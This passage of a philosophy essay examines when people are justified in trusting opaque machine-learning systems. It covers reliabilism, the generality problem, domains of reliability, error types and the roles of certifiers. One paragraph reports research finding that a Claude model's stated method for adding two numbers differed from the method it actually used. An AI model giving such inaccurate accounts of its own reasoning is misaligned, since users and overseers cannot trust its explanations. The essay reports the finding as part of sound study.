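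Mitchell (2019), in *Instrumental Perspectivism*, is more hopeful about extending the standards for instruments to machine learning. Her example is nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which scientists use to locate the atoms in a protein. They place the protein in a strong magnetic field, disturb its atomic nuclei with a radio pulse, and measure the signal that the nuclei emit as they settle. Physicists reported a signal from water in 1941 but couldn't replicate it well enough, and two laboratories succeeded in 1946. A 1970 lecture showed that NMR, which studies proteins in solution, and X-ray studies of protein crystals could give similar structures. Mitchell concludes that trust in an instrument rests on a theory of how it works, on replication, and on agreement with other methods, and that all three can also support trust in a machine-learning model.

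Agreement between methods is persuasive to the extent that they would go wrong in different ways. NMR and X-ray crystallography meet this condition, but two classifiers trained on the same photographs may easily make the same mistakes. The theory Mitchell has in mind for machine learning is about which learning methods suit which problems. It is a useful theory of how to make models, but Duede would say that scientists still don't know what a particular model has learned.

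### Looking inside, and reading what the model writes

Duede's argument depends on the state of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. He wrote that the tools available in 2022 were mostly local. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of a picture that the output is most sensitive to. This may help with that picture, but it doesn't give a general rule about when the model works. He also saw no good reason to believe that these networks contain general rules that people could understand.

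Researchers have since made progress. In its 2025 work on tracing the thoughts of a language model, Anthropic followed some of the steps by which a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the total, while another works out the last digit exactly. People can understand this procedure, so Duede's doubt now looks too strong. But Anthropic also reported that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and knowing how a model adds two numbers falls far short of knowing when its medical advice is wrong. To trust a model as they trust a simulation, scientists would need to know the principles behind a whole class of answers and when those principles fail.

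Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which matters more for the comparison with experts. If a model writes a proof, a mathematician or a proof-checking program can go through it line by line. A correct proof establishes the theorem whatever produced it, so people can now evaluate the reasons for answers like this. The user can then rely on the proof without knowing where the model is reliable.

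The doctor is in a harder position. Suppose a newer system writes that a lesion is probably malignant because it has an irregular border and uneven colour. She can check the border and the colour, but she can't tell whether they deserve so much weight unless she could have made the diagnosis herself. The written reasons may also differ from the process that produced the answer. When Anthropic asked its model how it had added the two numbers, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, although it had actually used a different method.

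Human experts aren't always better than AI systems at giving reasons. London notes that doctors often have to judge how a patient's age or other illnesses will change a drug's effect, and that it may be unclear what information they use. But a doctor can be held accountable for her judgement. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, notes that most accounts of scientific collaboration require trust between people who can hold one another accountable, and argues that opaque AI creates a problem for these accounts.

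*Of opaque oracles* replies with the case of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. It argues that scientists may rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and established its reliability for a given context. Hardwig's chain might then also end with someone whose only evidence for a particular prediction is that the system is reliable for proteins of this kind, which would meet the domain requirement. Scorzato (2024) would not accept this if the evidence were purely statistical, because he holds that assessing a model's reliability requires being able to interpret it. That seems too strong for a narrow system with plenty of test cases, but more plausible where test cases are lacking.

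### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

London observes that medicine is less like engineering than people suppose. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. Theories have also done harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that where causal knowledge is poor, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation. He would restrict an AI system to tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and would have developers look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate.

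In arguing against requiring explanations, London discusses a well-known model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked people with asthma as safer than average, because hospitals tend to send them straight to intensive care, where they do well. The researchers who reported this preferred a less accurate model that people could read and correct. London replied that the ranking was right about who would die under normal care, and wrong only about who would be in most danger without treatment.

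This is a good reply, but the case also shows a limitation of testing. The model's ranking of asthmatics would have passed a test on the hospital's own records. Someone had to notice what the model had learned, or think hard about how the hospital had treated its patients, to see that the model was unsafe for deciding whom to treat first.

Duede could accept everything London says about aspirin. Aspirin acts on the body through a physical process, so people can trust it, as they trust litmus, without a theory once they know its limits. Both think that someone must find the limits, but they disagree about whether testing can do it for a learned model. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that even a doctor with good evidence that a system is reliable may be right about her patient only by luck, since as far as she can tell the answer could easily have been false. If so, she doesn't know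 that the answer is true, though it might still be sensible for her to act on it.

### The boundaries of reliability

Ratti and Zuchowski's *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) develops London's comparison into a more detailed proposal. It begins with *clinical translation*, the process of finding out how to use a molecule as a treatment. London and Jonathan Kimmelman had argued that a molecule becomes a treatment only once researchers discover the dose and timing, the patients it suits, and the outcomes to expect, which together make up an "intervention ensemble". Researchers vary these components until they find where the drug has the best balance of benefit and risk, and the boundaries beyond which it is no longer useful.

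Ratti and Zuchowski explain the warrant for the results in reliabilist terms. The process is reliable if it mostly approves ensembles that work and rejects those that don't, even if nobody understands the molecule. (They mean "reliable" in a broader sense than Goldman's theory of justified belief.) Their equivalent for machine learning is a *learning ensemble*, with three dimensions:

- *the boundaries of reliability*, which cover the circumstances in which the makers built the system, including its intended users, its hardware and software, and its data;
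- *performance*, which covers how well it does, including on separate groups of patients, and why the makers chose those measures;
- *function*, which covers what people are supposed to use the output for, and the evidence that it serves that purpose.

They then distinguish two kinds of reliability. *Ensemble-reliability* is a system's disposition to give adequate outputs consistently in its original context. *Use-reliability* is its disposition to do so in a new context. One of their examples is systems that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A 2021 study found that these systems relied on features that probably reflected differences between datasets in patient positioning and X-ray angle.

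A model can have one kind of reliability without the other. Suppose most of the positive images come from a hospital that X-rays patients lying down, and most of the negative ones from a hospital that X-rays them standing. A model that has learned only to distinguish patients lying down from patients standing will do well on new images from these two hospitals. At a third hospital, where everyone stands, it will classify nearly everyone as healthy. Ratti and Zuchowski regard such shortcuts as a threat to both kinds of reliability. They recommend that the makers use images from many sources and record where the images came from, so that the third hospital could compare its practice with that of the source hospitals.

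Such records can expose a fault without anyone looking inside the model. In 2020 researchers reported that a model could detect cancer from traces of microbial DNA with 95% to 100% accuracy across 32 types of tumour. A reanalysis in 2023 invalidated the finding. Databases of microbial genomes contain many mislabelled human sequences, so the supposed microbes could have been human DNA. Some of the species the model picked out live in extreme environments, and nobody had reported them in people. Biologists could recognise these warning signs because they knew about the data and about microbes.

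Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that transparency is redundant, because their framework can manage the risks of opacity without removing it. But they also say that people can anticipate some shifts only if they know which symptoms a model uses, or can relate what it has learned to what they know about the disease. Use-reliability raises the same difficulty, because it depends on whether a new context is similar to the original one, and somebody has to decide which similarities matter. Doctors can often do this for a drug even when they don't know why it works. They don't know exactly how lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they take care with patients whose kidneys are failing. With the skin classifier, nobody may know whether to worry about the camera, the lighting or the patient's age.

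Ratti and Zuchowski think that tools for explaining a model's outputs can reveal that a system is using a shortcut, although they can't show that the system works. For example, a tool might show that the system's answer depends on pixels that have nothing to do with the disease. A hospital that discovers this knows which difference to check between its own patients and those in the makers' data. This is close to what Duede hoped for when he proposed studying models by experiment, and it requires much less than a full account of how the model works.

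## Over which range of cases must the system be reliable?

Suppose the skin classifier reports "benign" for an atypical patient, and the doctor believes it. Process reliabilists say that her belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Her process can be described as relying on the classifier, which is right for 95% of all patients, or as relying on the classifier for an atypical patient, where it is right only 68% of the time. If justification requires 90% reliability, her belief is justified under the first description but not the second.

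### The generality problem

The same trouble arises for ordinary eyesight. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman called Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The sequence of events in her eyes and brain that caused her belief happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and this sequence belongs to endlessly many types, such as forming a belief by sight or judging a tree by its leaves. Because she is looking through a pane of glass, it even counts as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people are generally very bad at.

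Conee and Feldman call reliabilism "radically incomplete" unless it specifies which type of belief-forming process must be reliable. Choosing the type case by case doesn't help, since that is like explaining every horse race by saying that the suitable type of horse won. Choosing the type "belief based on good evidence" fails too, because the evidence would then justify the belief, rather than the reliability. Very narrow types also fail. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he takes to be the magic number for elms, so he concludes that the leaf is from an elm. If only elm leaves have that many notches, this exact process never goes wrong, but Jones's reasoning is still nonsense. The problem remains open, and *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) lists it among the main challenges to the theory.

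The question of range is especially awkward for learned models. When fog makes Smith's eyesight less reliable, she can usually tell, and she may look longer or hesitate. The doctor, by contrast, reads the classifier's one-word output and believes it, whether the classifier is at its most or least reliable.

### Counting every possible input

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman built an argument on this in 2023. He distinguishes what type of process someone used from which uses of it should count towards its success rate. He accepts a broad type, believing what the AI system outputs, and asks only which uses should count.

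Buijsman argues that nearly every model is unreliable if every possible input counts. Most possible arrangements of pixels are static, and image classifiers often cannot answer "none of these". They can also misclassify realistic pictures. Alcorn and colleagues showed in 2019 that an image classifier of that time recognised a school bus and a motor scooter with full confidence in their usual positions. But it classified a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned school bus as a snowplough, and it misclassified 97% of the possible poses. Yet people do seem to gain justified beliefs from systems like this one, which was very good at recognising vehicles standing on their wheels. Buijsman concludes that reliability must be measured over a smaller range of inputs.

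Conee and Feldman use William Alston's definition, on which a process is reliable if it mostly yields truths in situations "of the sort we typically encounter". This excludes static and most overturned buses, but it doesn't help with Buijsman's other main example, programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested such programs and found that accuracy was about 99% for white men and, in the worst case, about 65% for darker-skinned women. People typically encounter faces from both groups, so the definition excludes neither. If half the photographs came from each group, overall accuracy would be 82%, and a reliabilist who used that figure would have to treat the answers for both groups alike.

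Most reliabilists who have tried to solve the generality problem define the type of process by what goes on in the believer's head. That is the same in all of these cases, so on their definition one can't keep the wide range of cases and separate them by narrowing the type instead. Jack Lyons accepts the consequence. He imagines a birdwatcher who identifies every species by the same method and, without knowing it, is much better with some species than others. Lyons says all her beliefs about birds can be equally justified.

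James Beebe proposed dividing the process by every factor that affects its success rate. This separates the two groups of faces, but it is hard to stop there. The classifier errs on 2% of typical patients, and some combination of features presumably distinguishes the patients it gets wrong from the rest. Dividing by those features too leaves some groups for which the classifier is always right and others for which it is always wrong. Every true belief then counts as reliably formed and every false one as unreliably formed, so reliability is no longer distinct from truth.

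### Training data, intentions and normal use

So Buijsman needs a smaller range that someone could identify without first checking where the system succeeds. Peter Graham had suggested that a process should be reliable in normal circumstances, meaning those in which it acquired its function. For a young bird's eyesight, these are the surroundings in which its species evolved. A model acquires its function in training, so the normal cases would be those that resemble the training data.

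Buijsman objects that the makers may have left out normal cases. One road-sign classifier misread stop signs with a few pieces of tape on them, and we would naturally complain that the data were inadequate, rather than that somebody had put the sign in an abnormal place.

Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, rejects the same standard for a different reason. Some researchers have proposed discarding a generative model's outputs when they fall where the real data are sparse. In science, such an output may be an error or a discovery, so Rathkopf judges it by whether it is right about its subject, such as a protein or the weather.

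The designers' intentions are not a good way to define the range either. Designers can be too ambitious, and a system can also turn out to do more than they intended. Buijsman thinks the makers of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, probably meant only to build a larger version of its predecessor, and then found that it could do many more tasks than they expected. It would be odd if users were unjustified in relying on it for those tasks just because nobody had planned them.

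"Normal" could still have its everyday sense, or it could mean the cases likely to come up in use. The gender classifiers are a counterexample to both readings, because nearly everybody's face is normal and people used these programs on the whole population.

### Similar inputs and similar answers

Buijsman's own proposal is to judge whether a belief is justified by counting the system's successes on inputs that differ from the actual one only in small and plausible ways. In a photograph of a face, a changed expression is a plausible difference, but a third eye is not. For a photograph of a white man, the inputs that count are mostly photographs of other white men, on which the gender classifier does well, but for a photograph of a Black woman they are mostly photographs of other Black women, on which it does badly.

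He also restricts which cases count according to the content of the judgement. Image classifiers have been good at recognising teapots and hammers and poor at recognising screens and printers. If the system reports a hammer, its record with printers is irrelevant. One should count only similar cases in which it reports a hammer or misses one.

Finally, the success must not be an accident. David Henderson and Terence Horgan imagine Fortuna, who saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, so she now takes every yellow building for a barn. She is in a district full of painted barn fronts, where all the yellow buildings are real barns and all the others are fakes. Her method works perfectly there, but only by luck. A gender classifier's success with white men is different, because its makers trained it mostly on white men's faces. Buijsman leaves a full account of this difference for later work.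 He needs one because a model that has learned a shortcut also owes its local success to its training, and it isn't obvious that training on skewed data makes success less lucky.

### False alarms and misses

The restriction by content matters because systems that are "right 95% of the time" can make very different kinds of error. *Dimensional Reliabilism* (Palermos 2023) distinguishes four success rates, each of which fits the usual definition of reliability as producing many more true beliefs than false ones. Its example is a cat detector that examines 11 cats and 1,090 other animals. The detector correctly labels 10 of the cats and 1,000 of the other animals, but it misses one cat and mislabels 90 other animals as cats.

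| Measure | What it gives | Cat detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of "cat" answers that are right | 10/100 = 10% |
| Negative predictive value | share of "not a cat" answers that are right | 1,000/1,001 = 99.9% |
| Recall | share of cats that it finds | 10/11 = 91% |
| Specificity | share of other animals that it labels correctly | 1,000/1,090 = 92% |

Overall the detector is right about 92% of the animals, but when it says "cat" it is wrong nine times out of ten.

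Palermos argues that which measure matters depends on what someone wants to know. A doctor with plenty of a cheap medicine wants to find nearly everyone who has the virus, so she needs high recall. If the medicine runs short, she also needs precision, to avoid wasting it on healthy people. A collector deciding whether to buy one painting needs only precision if the test classifies it as a Picasso.

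This suggests a correction to Buijsman's range of cases. A detector might label only 10 of 100 cats as "cat" and never apply that label to anything else. His range includes the 90 cats it missed, so its success rate over that range is 10%. But anyone who believes its "cat" labels is always right. The misses matter to someone who wants to find all the cats, but they hardly seem relevant to whether a belief based on one of those labels is justified.

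The mix of cases matters too. If the first detector were used in a shelter where half the animals are cats, and its recall and specificity stayed the same, its precision would rise from 10% to about 92%. So if a specification describes each kind of animal but not how common each kind is, the user can't tell how far to trust the detector when it reports a cat.

### How similar, and how wide?

Buijsman's proposal depends heavily on what counts as "similar". Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, shows that comparing images pixel by pixel can be a poor way to judge this. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, many pixels in her chest X-ray would have changed, but the X-ray would have been much the same for any medical purpose. Conversely, if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the pixels would be identical even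 though the situations were very different.

The data also don't determine which measure of similarity to use. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) connects this difficulty to an old problem about probability. If the probability of an event is the share of similar events that turn out the same way, it depends on what one counts as similar, and so do the predictions of a learned model. Skin colour and sex seem the obvious features by which to compare faces partly because Buolamwini and Gebru had already found that accuracy varied with them. The mix of diseases mattered most for the dermatology model that Rikhye and colleagues tested, but a doctor can't group patients by disease before diagnosing them.

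The width of the range is just as hard to settle. Lyons imagines someone who multiplies two numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but that is the only one of the nine pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 3 for which it works, and the only one of the hundred pairs from 1 to 10. Nobody would call the belief that 2 × 2 = 4 justified if it came from this method, yet the method is perfectly reliable over a range containing only that pair. Buijsman answers that a range must have some minimum size and that nobody may choose it by looking at where the method succeeds. These conditions rule out the adder, but they don't settle whether the range for an atypical patient should include only atypical patients (68%), everyone (95%) or something in between.

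The range also extends over time. In *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, Frise (2017) asks which period of a method's history counts. His example is storm forecasting, which improved with better instruments and might get worse if the climate becomes more erratic. Buijsman mentions models that predicted demand for products well until the pandemic changed what people bought. Suppose such a model made the same number of forecasts each month and was right 95% of the time for 24 months, then 50% of the time for two. Its accuracy over the whole period is about 92%, but anyone ordering stock in the last month would be relying on forecasts that were right only half the time. Frise thinks that every way of choosing the period has implausible results, and takes this as a reason to drop reliability from the theory of justification. A less drastic response is to give recent cases the most weight,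 but this still requires deciding how recent they must be.

### Could the answer easily have been wrong?

Vandenburgh is interested in knowledge, so he asks for more than reliability and uses a condition called *safety*. As Beddor defines it, a belief is safe if it is true in all the nearest possible situations in which the person forms it by the same method. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief, but it isn't safe, because if she had looked a minute later, she would have believed the same thing and been wrong.

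One of Vandenburgh's cases is a COVID-19 detector that can't tell COVID from SARS, another coronavirus disease. Where SARS is very rare, the detector's diagnoses may be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses of COVID are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same answer. Vandenburgh holds that an attacker who could fool a system threatens knowledge only if such attacks are likely where people use it.

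Vandenburgh's range therefore depends on where the system is, whereas Buijsman's depends on what the input is like. For the SARS case, Vandenburgh's seems better, since a doctor needs to know about the patients she might see. But safety is very demanding. If the classifier's errors on typical patients are scattered among people who look just like the ones it gets right, any typical patient could easily have been one of the 2% it gets wrong, and the doctor might never know that a lesion is benign. She could still be justified in believing it, because justification, unlike safety, allows for some error.

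### Does anyone have to know the range?

On Buijsman's view, the range of cases determines whether a belief is justified, even if nobody can state that range. The doctor may read "benign" for both a typical and an atypical patient and be justified in believing it only for the typical one. Neither she nor the system's makers need to know that there are two kinds of patient. If Buijsman is right, the domain requirement is false as a claim about justification, because justification depends on how often the system succeeds in cases like this one, and nobody needs grounds for a belief about that success rate.

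But Buijsman's argument also helps the requirement's defenders, who have to explain why the doctor can't just match her confidence to the system's average reliability. He can say that the average includes too many patients unlike hers. His explanation depends on the system's reliability being uneven, though, and not on her ignorance of where it is uneven. He grants that someone who unknowingly relies on a system where it does badly may be blameless, and that relying on it may even be the only rational thing to do.

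Rathkopf also starts from reliabilism but ends up closer to the domain requirement. He discusses SEEDS, a generative weather model that uses a few conventional forecasts to produce hundreds of possible versions of a future day's weather. Its record on past weather is a reason to trust it only if the test conditions were relevantly similar to those ahead. To judge that, he says, forecasters need background knowledge about which conditions affect its performance.

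The two views are compatible if Buijsman is describing what makes a belief justified and Rathkopf is describing what gives someone a reason to expect a system to succeed. A hospital deciding whether to buy the classifier needs such a reason. It can't observe the success rate among patients like the next one, so it has to estimate the rate from patients it has already tested, and somebody must decide which of them are similar enough to the next patient to count.

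## Who has to know where the system is reliable?

Somebody has to decide which tested patients resemble the next one. The doctor is badly placed to do this because she has never seen the makers' data, but so are the makers, who have never seen her patient. Inspectors may have examined the classifier before the hospital bought it, and other researchers may have published criticisms that she hasn't read. If an answer is warranted only when someone has grounds for a belief about where the system is reliable, it matters whether that person must be the doctor or could be a maker, an inspector or another researcher.

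### Computational reliabilism

One answer is that nobody has to know. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people in general implicitly adopt reliabilism about machine learning. The most developed version of the view is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek (2018) set out in *Grounds for trust*. They were writing about computer simulations. Their formula is Goldman's, with the process narrowed to a computation:

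if S's believing p at time t results from m, then S's belief in p at t is justified,

where p is a proposition about the results of a simulation and m is a reliable simulation. Suppose a simulation forecasts that a flu epidemic will peak in February. By this formula, an official who believes the forecast is justified if the simulation is reliable, whether or not she could say why it is.

People still need some way to find out which simulations are reliable. Since they can't do it by following the computation, Durán and Formanek look for evidence outside it, and they list four sources:

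- *verification and validation*, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the world;
- *robustness analysis*, which checks whether quite different models give the same result;
- *a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations*, from which programmers learn which techniques to keep;
- *expert knowledge*, which goes into the assumptions and into judging whether a result is plausible.

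They consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own, and verification and validation stronger ones. Climate scientists, however, have to rely on expertise because validation data are scarce.

Durán and Formanek's example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model's estimate of the share of people infected was 5% to 10% higher because it left out the detailed structure of people's contacts. The agreement therefore gives much more reason to trust the simulations about the date of the peak than about its size. Validation is also specific to particular conditions. In an engineering account that Durán and Formanek cite, validators measure a model's accuracy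 against experiments, use the result to estimate its accuracy under the conditions of intended use, and ask whether that is good enough. Someone who has done this has more or less met the domain requirement.

The theory is also less externalist than its formula suggests. Durán and Formanek complain that ordinary process reliabilism can't explain why scientists bother with such checks. They therefore bring back what philosophers call the JJ-principle, on which a method gives justified beliefs only if the method is itself justified. They don't apply it to the simulation's results, which a researcher may justifiably believe because the simulation is reliable. But if she thinks that a verification procedure is reliable, she has to give reasons. (They admit that they can't say where the chain of reliable processes ends, which is the regress that KR ran into.)

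It isn't clear whether the official's belief about February is justified before anyone gives reasons. If it is, the reasons matter only to people who want to claim that the simulation is reliable. If it isn't justified until someone can give them, the formula is missing a condition. Schmidt and Blatt call the theory a hybrid and think the demand for reasons makes sense only if the theory is meant to guide action. This seems the best reading, because nobody can follow the advice to rely on reliable simulations without some way of telling which ones are reliable.

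### What counts as evidence of reliability?

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and the handling of data. The second is scientific practice, or how well the system incorporates the concepts and theories of its field. The third is what he calls the social construction of reliability, the debate and replication through which communities come to accept or reject a system.

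To illustrate why technical performance is not enough, Durán uses a classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. They reported a score of 0.954, which measures how often the classifier ranks a random photograph from the criminal group above a random one from the other group. Durán mistakes it for the share of photographs classified correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the classifier on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently learned something from the real labels.

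Durán judges the classifier unreliable because it has no connection with any theory of crime. This is an odd verdict for a reliabilist, because if the classifier were right about nearly everyone, its lack of criminology wouldn't make it wrong more often. A better complaint is that Wu and Zhang tested it only on photographs from their own collection, where the two groups might differ in ways that have nothing to do with crime. Durán himself wonders whether the classifier would be as accurate on a larger and more varied set. Criminology helps by giving people a reason to expect that the accuracy would drop.

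Other critics question the theory's basic concepts. Ferrario, in *Through the Sands of Time*, points out that if a reliable system is one that tends to give trustworthy predictions, the theory needs a definition of "trustworthy" to avoid being circular. He would also replace all-or-nothing belief in a system's trustworthiness with a degree of confidence, which is justified if the user formed it in a way that tends to match confidence to the system's actual trustworthiness. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, instead describe outputs as "epistemically adequate" for a task. For predictions this mostly means accuracy by the standards of the field, but where the stakes are high it also includes keeping to the system's scope of use.

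*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) raises three difficulties. One is how the indicators can give warrant to the system's results. A team can follow every good practice and still build a poor classifier, so a further argument is needed to show that this classifier is reliable, and that its result for this patient is warranted. Alvarado also argues that a system's internal features are indispensable to its reliability, and that opacity about errors is a separate problem. Schmidt and Blatt accept part of this, quoting his view that people need some information about a system's inner workings to get an idea of "the sources and the nature of possible errors".

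### One terrible mistake

Humphreys, who gave epistemic opacity its usual definition, objected to reliabilism about algorithms in a 2020 talk. He thought a single mistake can be bad enough to show a system is not a source of knowledge, even if it hardly changes the success rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses the objection using the example of a face-recognition program that has correctly identified many suspects and then picks out an innocent person.

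Humphreys's point is about knowledge, not just about how much a false accusation matters and so how high the required success rate should be. Suppose a geography student names a thousand capitals correctly and then says that Paris is the capital of Asia. Her score is still 99.9%, but her teacher will suspect that she has memorised a list without knowing what a capital is. An error can be evidence about how someone has been getting the right answers, and so about where their answers will stop being right.

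Durán also discusses Ariane 5, the European rocket that broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, and the engineers hadn't properly checked that it suited the new rocket's flight path. Counting the software's earlier successes would not have revealed the problem, but someone who had asked which velocities it worked for could have found it.

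Durán's reply depends on what caused the error. If the fault was random, the system is still reliable and its users were unlucky. To check, he proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If the same terrible error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. This test has limited use for a learned model such as the skin classifier, which would repeat nearly all its mistakes, making them count as systematic.

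Durán proposes three remedies for systematic errors. If conditions have changed, people should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. For example, border guards would stop relying on a face-recognition program while travellers wear masks. If people have been judging reliability by the wrong evidence, they must switch to better evidence once it is available. And if nobody has thought of the relevant evidence, Durán relies on the wider community to notice it. His example is NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. It wrongly flagged a patient, Kathryn, because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name.

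These remedies protect the claim that a system is reliable by limiting it to faces without masks or patients without medicated pets, so somebody has to know the limits. Guards can see whether a person is wearing a mask, but nobody had thought about pets until a patient came to harm. Durán replies to Humphreys that errors are inevitable and no theory of knowledge can offer certainty. That is fair, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether her own case is one of the exceptions.

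### The same answer to two people

The discussion so far has treated reliability as a property of the system. Schmidt and Blatt object that a theory of justified belief should assess the whole process that produces a belief, including what the user does with the system's answer. Suppose their rescue robot displays "door, 100%" 100 times, 80 times in clear air, where it is always right, and 20 times in smoke, where it is right half the time. A novice believes the message every time and is right in 90 of the 100 cases. An expert who knows that the robot is unreliable in smoke believes the message in clear air and otherwise waits for a better view, so all her beliefs are true even though she uses the same robot.

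This gives externalists their own reason to care about the system's domain. The expert's knowledge of the domain makes her beliefs more reliable, which benefits her even if justification never requires anyone to know that a process is reliable. But the robot's makers could get the same result by turning the display off in smoke, and then the novice would do as well as the expert without knowing anything about the domain.

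In a more serious case from Schmidt and Blatt, the robot draws a radiation map for a police officer. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it can mislead in a contaminated laboratory where the source isn't solid. Gamma rays can also mask alpha and beta rays. An officer who doesn't know this could assume an unmarked room is safe.

The officer's situation may also affect how reliable the system needs to be. Schmidt and Blatt appeal to a well-known pair of examples about a man who wants to pay in a cheque on Friday, sees a long queue and goes home, because he remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If he risks only a small fine, people tend to say he knows the bank will be open, but if a late payment would be disastrous, they tend to say he doesn't know until he has checked. Philosophers dispute whether stakes can affect knowledge in this way. If they can, Schmidt and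 Blatt argue, dangerous uses require both a higher rate of true beliefs and more thorough reasons for thinking that the system achieves it. In that case, an inspector can't determine a system's competence domain without knowing what people will use it for.

Ferrario and colleagues also treat the human and the AI system as one process, and ask when a third party may accept its result. On their definition, a patient is justified in believing a diagnosis that her doctor reached with an AI system if and only if a reliable interaction between the two produced it. One sign of a reliable interaction is that the pair does better than either would alone. They report a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that the pairs often beat the humans alone but, on average, did not beat the better of the two partners. On prediction tasks, the pairs did significantly worse than the better partner.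 A patient therefore can't assume that a doctor will catch the AI system's mistakes. Even a pair that does better overall may do worse for some groups of patients.

### User, developer, certifier or community?

Benjamin Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, puts much of the burden on the user. He asks when someone should defer to an AI system that is in a better position than she is to judge questions of a certain kind. On one view, she should replace her own reasons with the system's answer, since mixing in the judgement of a less reliable person will tend to make the result worse. Lange thinks she should treat the answer as a weighty reason alongside her own. She should defer by default to a system with recognised authority in a domain, but withhold or reconsider if

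- the question lies outside the system's validated domain;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't take into account.

He thinks that few current systems qualify for such deference, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

The condition about the domain is the hardest for a user to apply. The doctor can notice that a colleague disagrees, but she can't tell that her patient lies outside the validated domain unless someone has told her what the domain is. Lange's account gives her a sensible role, but she can fill it only after someone else has specified the domain.

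Sanford Goldberg's *Epistemically engineered environments* (2020) describes how people can rely on instruments they can't assess, because others have arranged the environment to make this safe. A parent using a thermometer needs no theory of measurement and no record of its readings. The arrangement also keeps her using it where it is reliable without her having to think about it, since people buy fever thermometers to take body temperatures. A hospital could do something similar by connecting the skin classifier only to an approved camera in clinics where it has tested the classifier. The doctor could then rely on the classifier while knowing very little about it, but someone in the hospital would need to know where it is reliable.

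The developers know most about how they built the system, but they know less about where people will use it, and they have a reason to be optimistic. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Durán takes this to show that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because local doctors can be wrong too and, as he notes, reporters found that many of IBM's claims were exaggerated. Still, it shows why a hospital in Seoul shouldn't rely on figures from American hospitals.

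Schmidt and Blatt therefore give the main role to certifiers, independent institutions that assess systems by recognised standards. They want developers to give certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main components and design choices, the problems the developers expect in particular uses, and what they have done about them. They add that certifiers should check whether users understand the system's limits, and may need to run something like a clinical trial. Schmidt and Blatt think people in liberal democracies can usually trust certifiers, because free speech allows others to expose misconduct.

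Sometimes no single institution knows at the start where a system is reliable. Durán describes how researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, which would be dangerous for people with poor immunity. The original researchers largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. People learned the limits of the recommendation through this public argument, and Durán counts such debates as part of the social construction of reliability. He also thinks that teams who build algorithms benefit from a division of cognitive labour, in which one person notices what another has missed. The critics of baricitinib did much the same for the original researchers, though they worked outside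 the team.

Dividing the labour creates a problem that none of these accounts quite solves. Suppose the classifier's developers know that it fails on lesions under fingernails, and the doctor knows that her patient's lesion is under a fingernail. Together they know enough to distrust the classifier's answer, but if they never speak, the doctor will believe it. In the same way, an answer can be good without anyone being in a position to say so. The domain requirement is met only if someone has grounds for believing both that the system is reliable in D and that this case lies in D. A certifier can usually supply grounds only for the first, and the user must supply them for the second. The certifier therefore has to describe D in terms that the user can check. A doctor can check for "lesions under fingernails" much more easily than for "images unlike the training data".

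### A DNA mixture in court

In the United States, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence puts this burden on the party that offers expert testimony. That party has to persuade the judge, among other things, that the testimony is the product of reliable methods and that the expert applied them reliably to the facts of the case. These two conditions are close to the two parts of the domain requirement.

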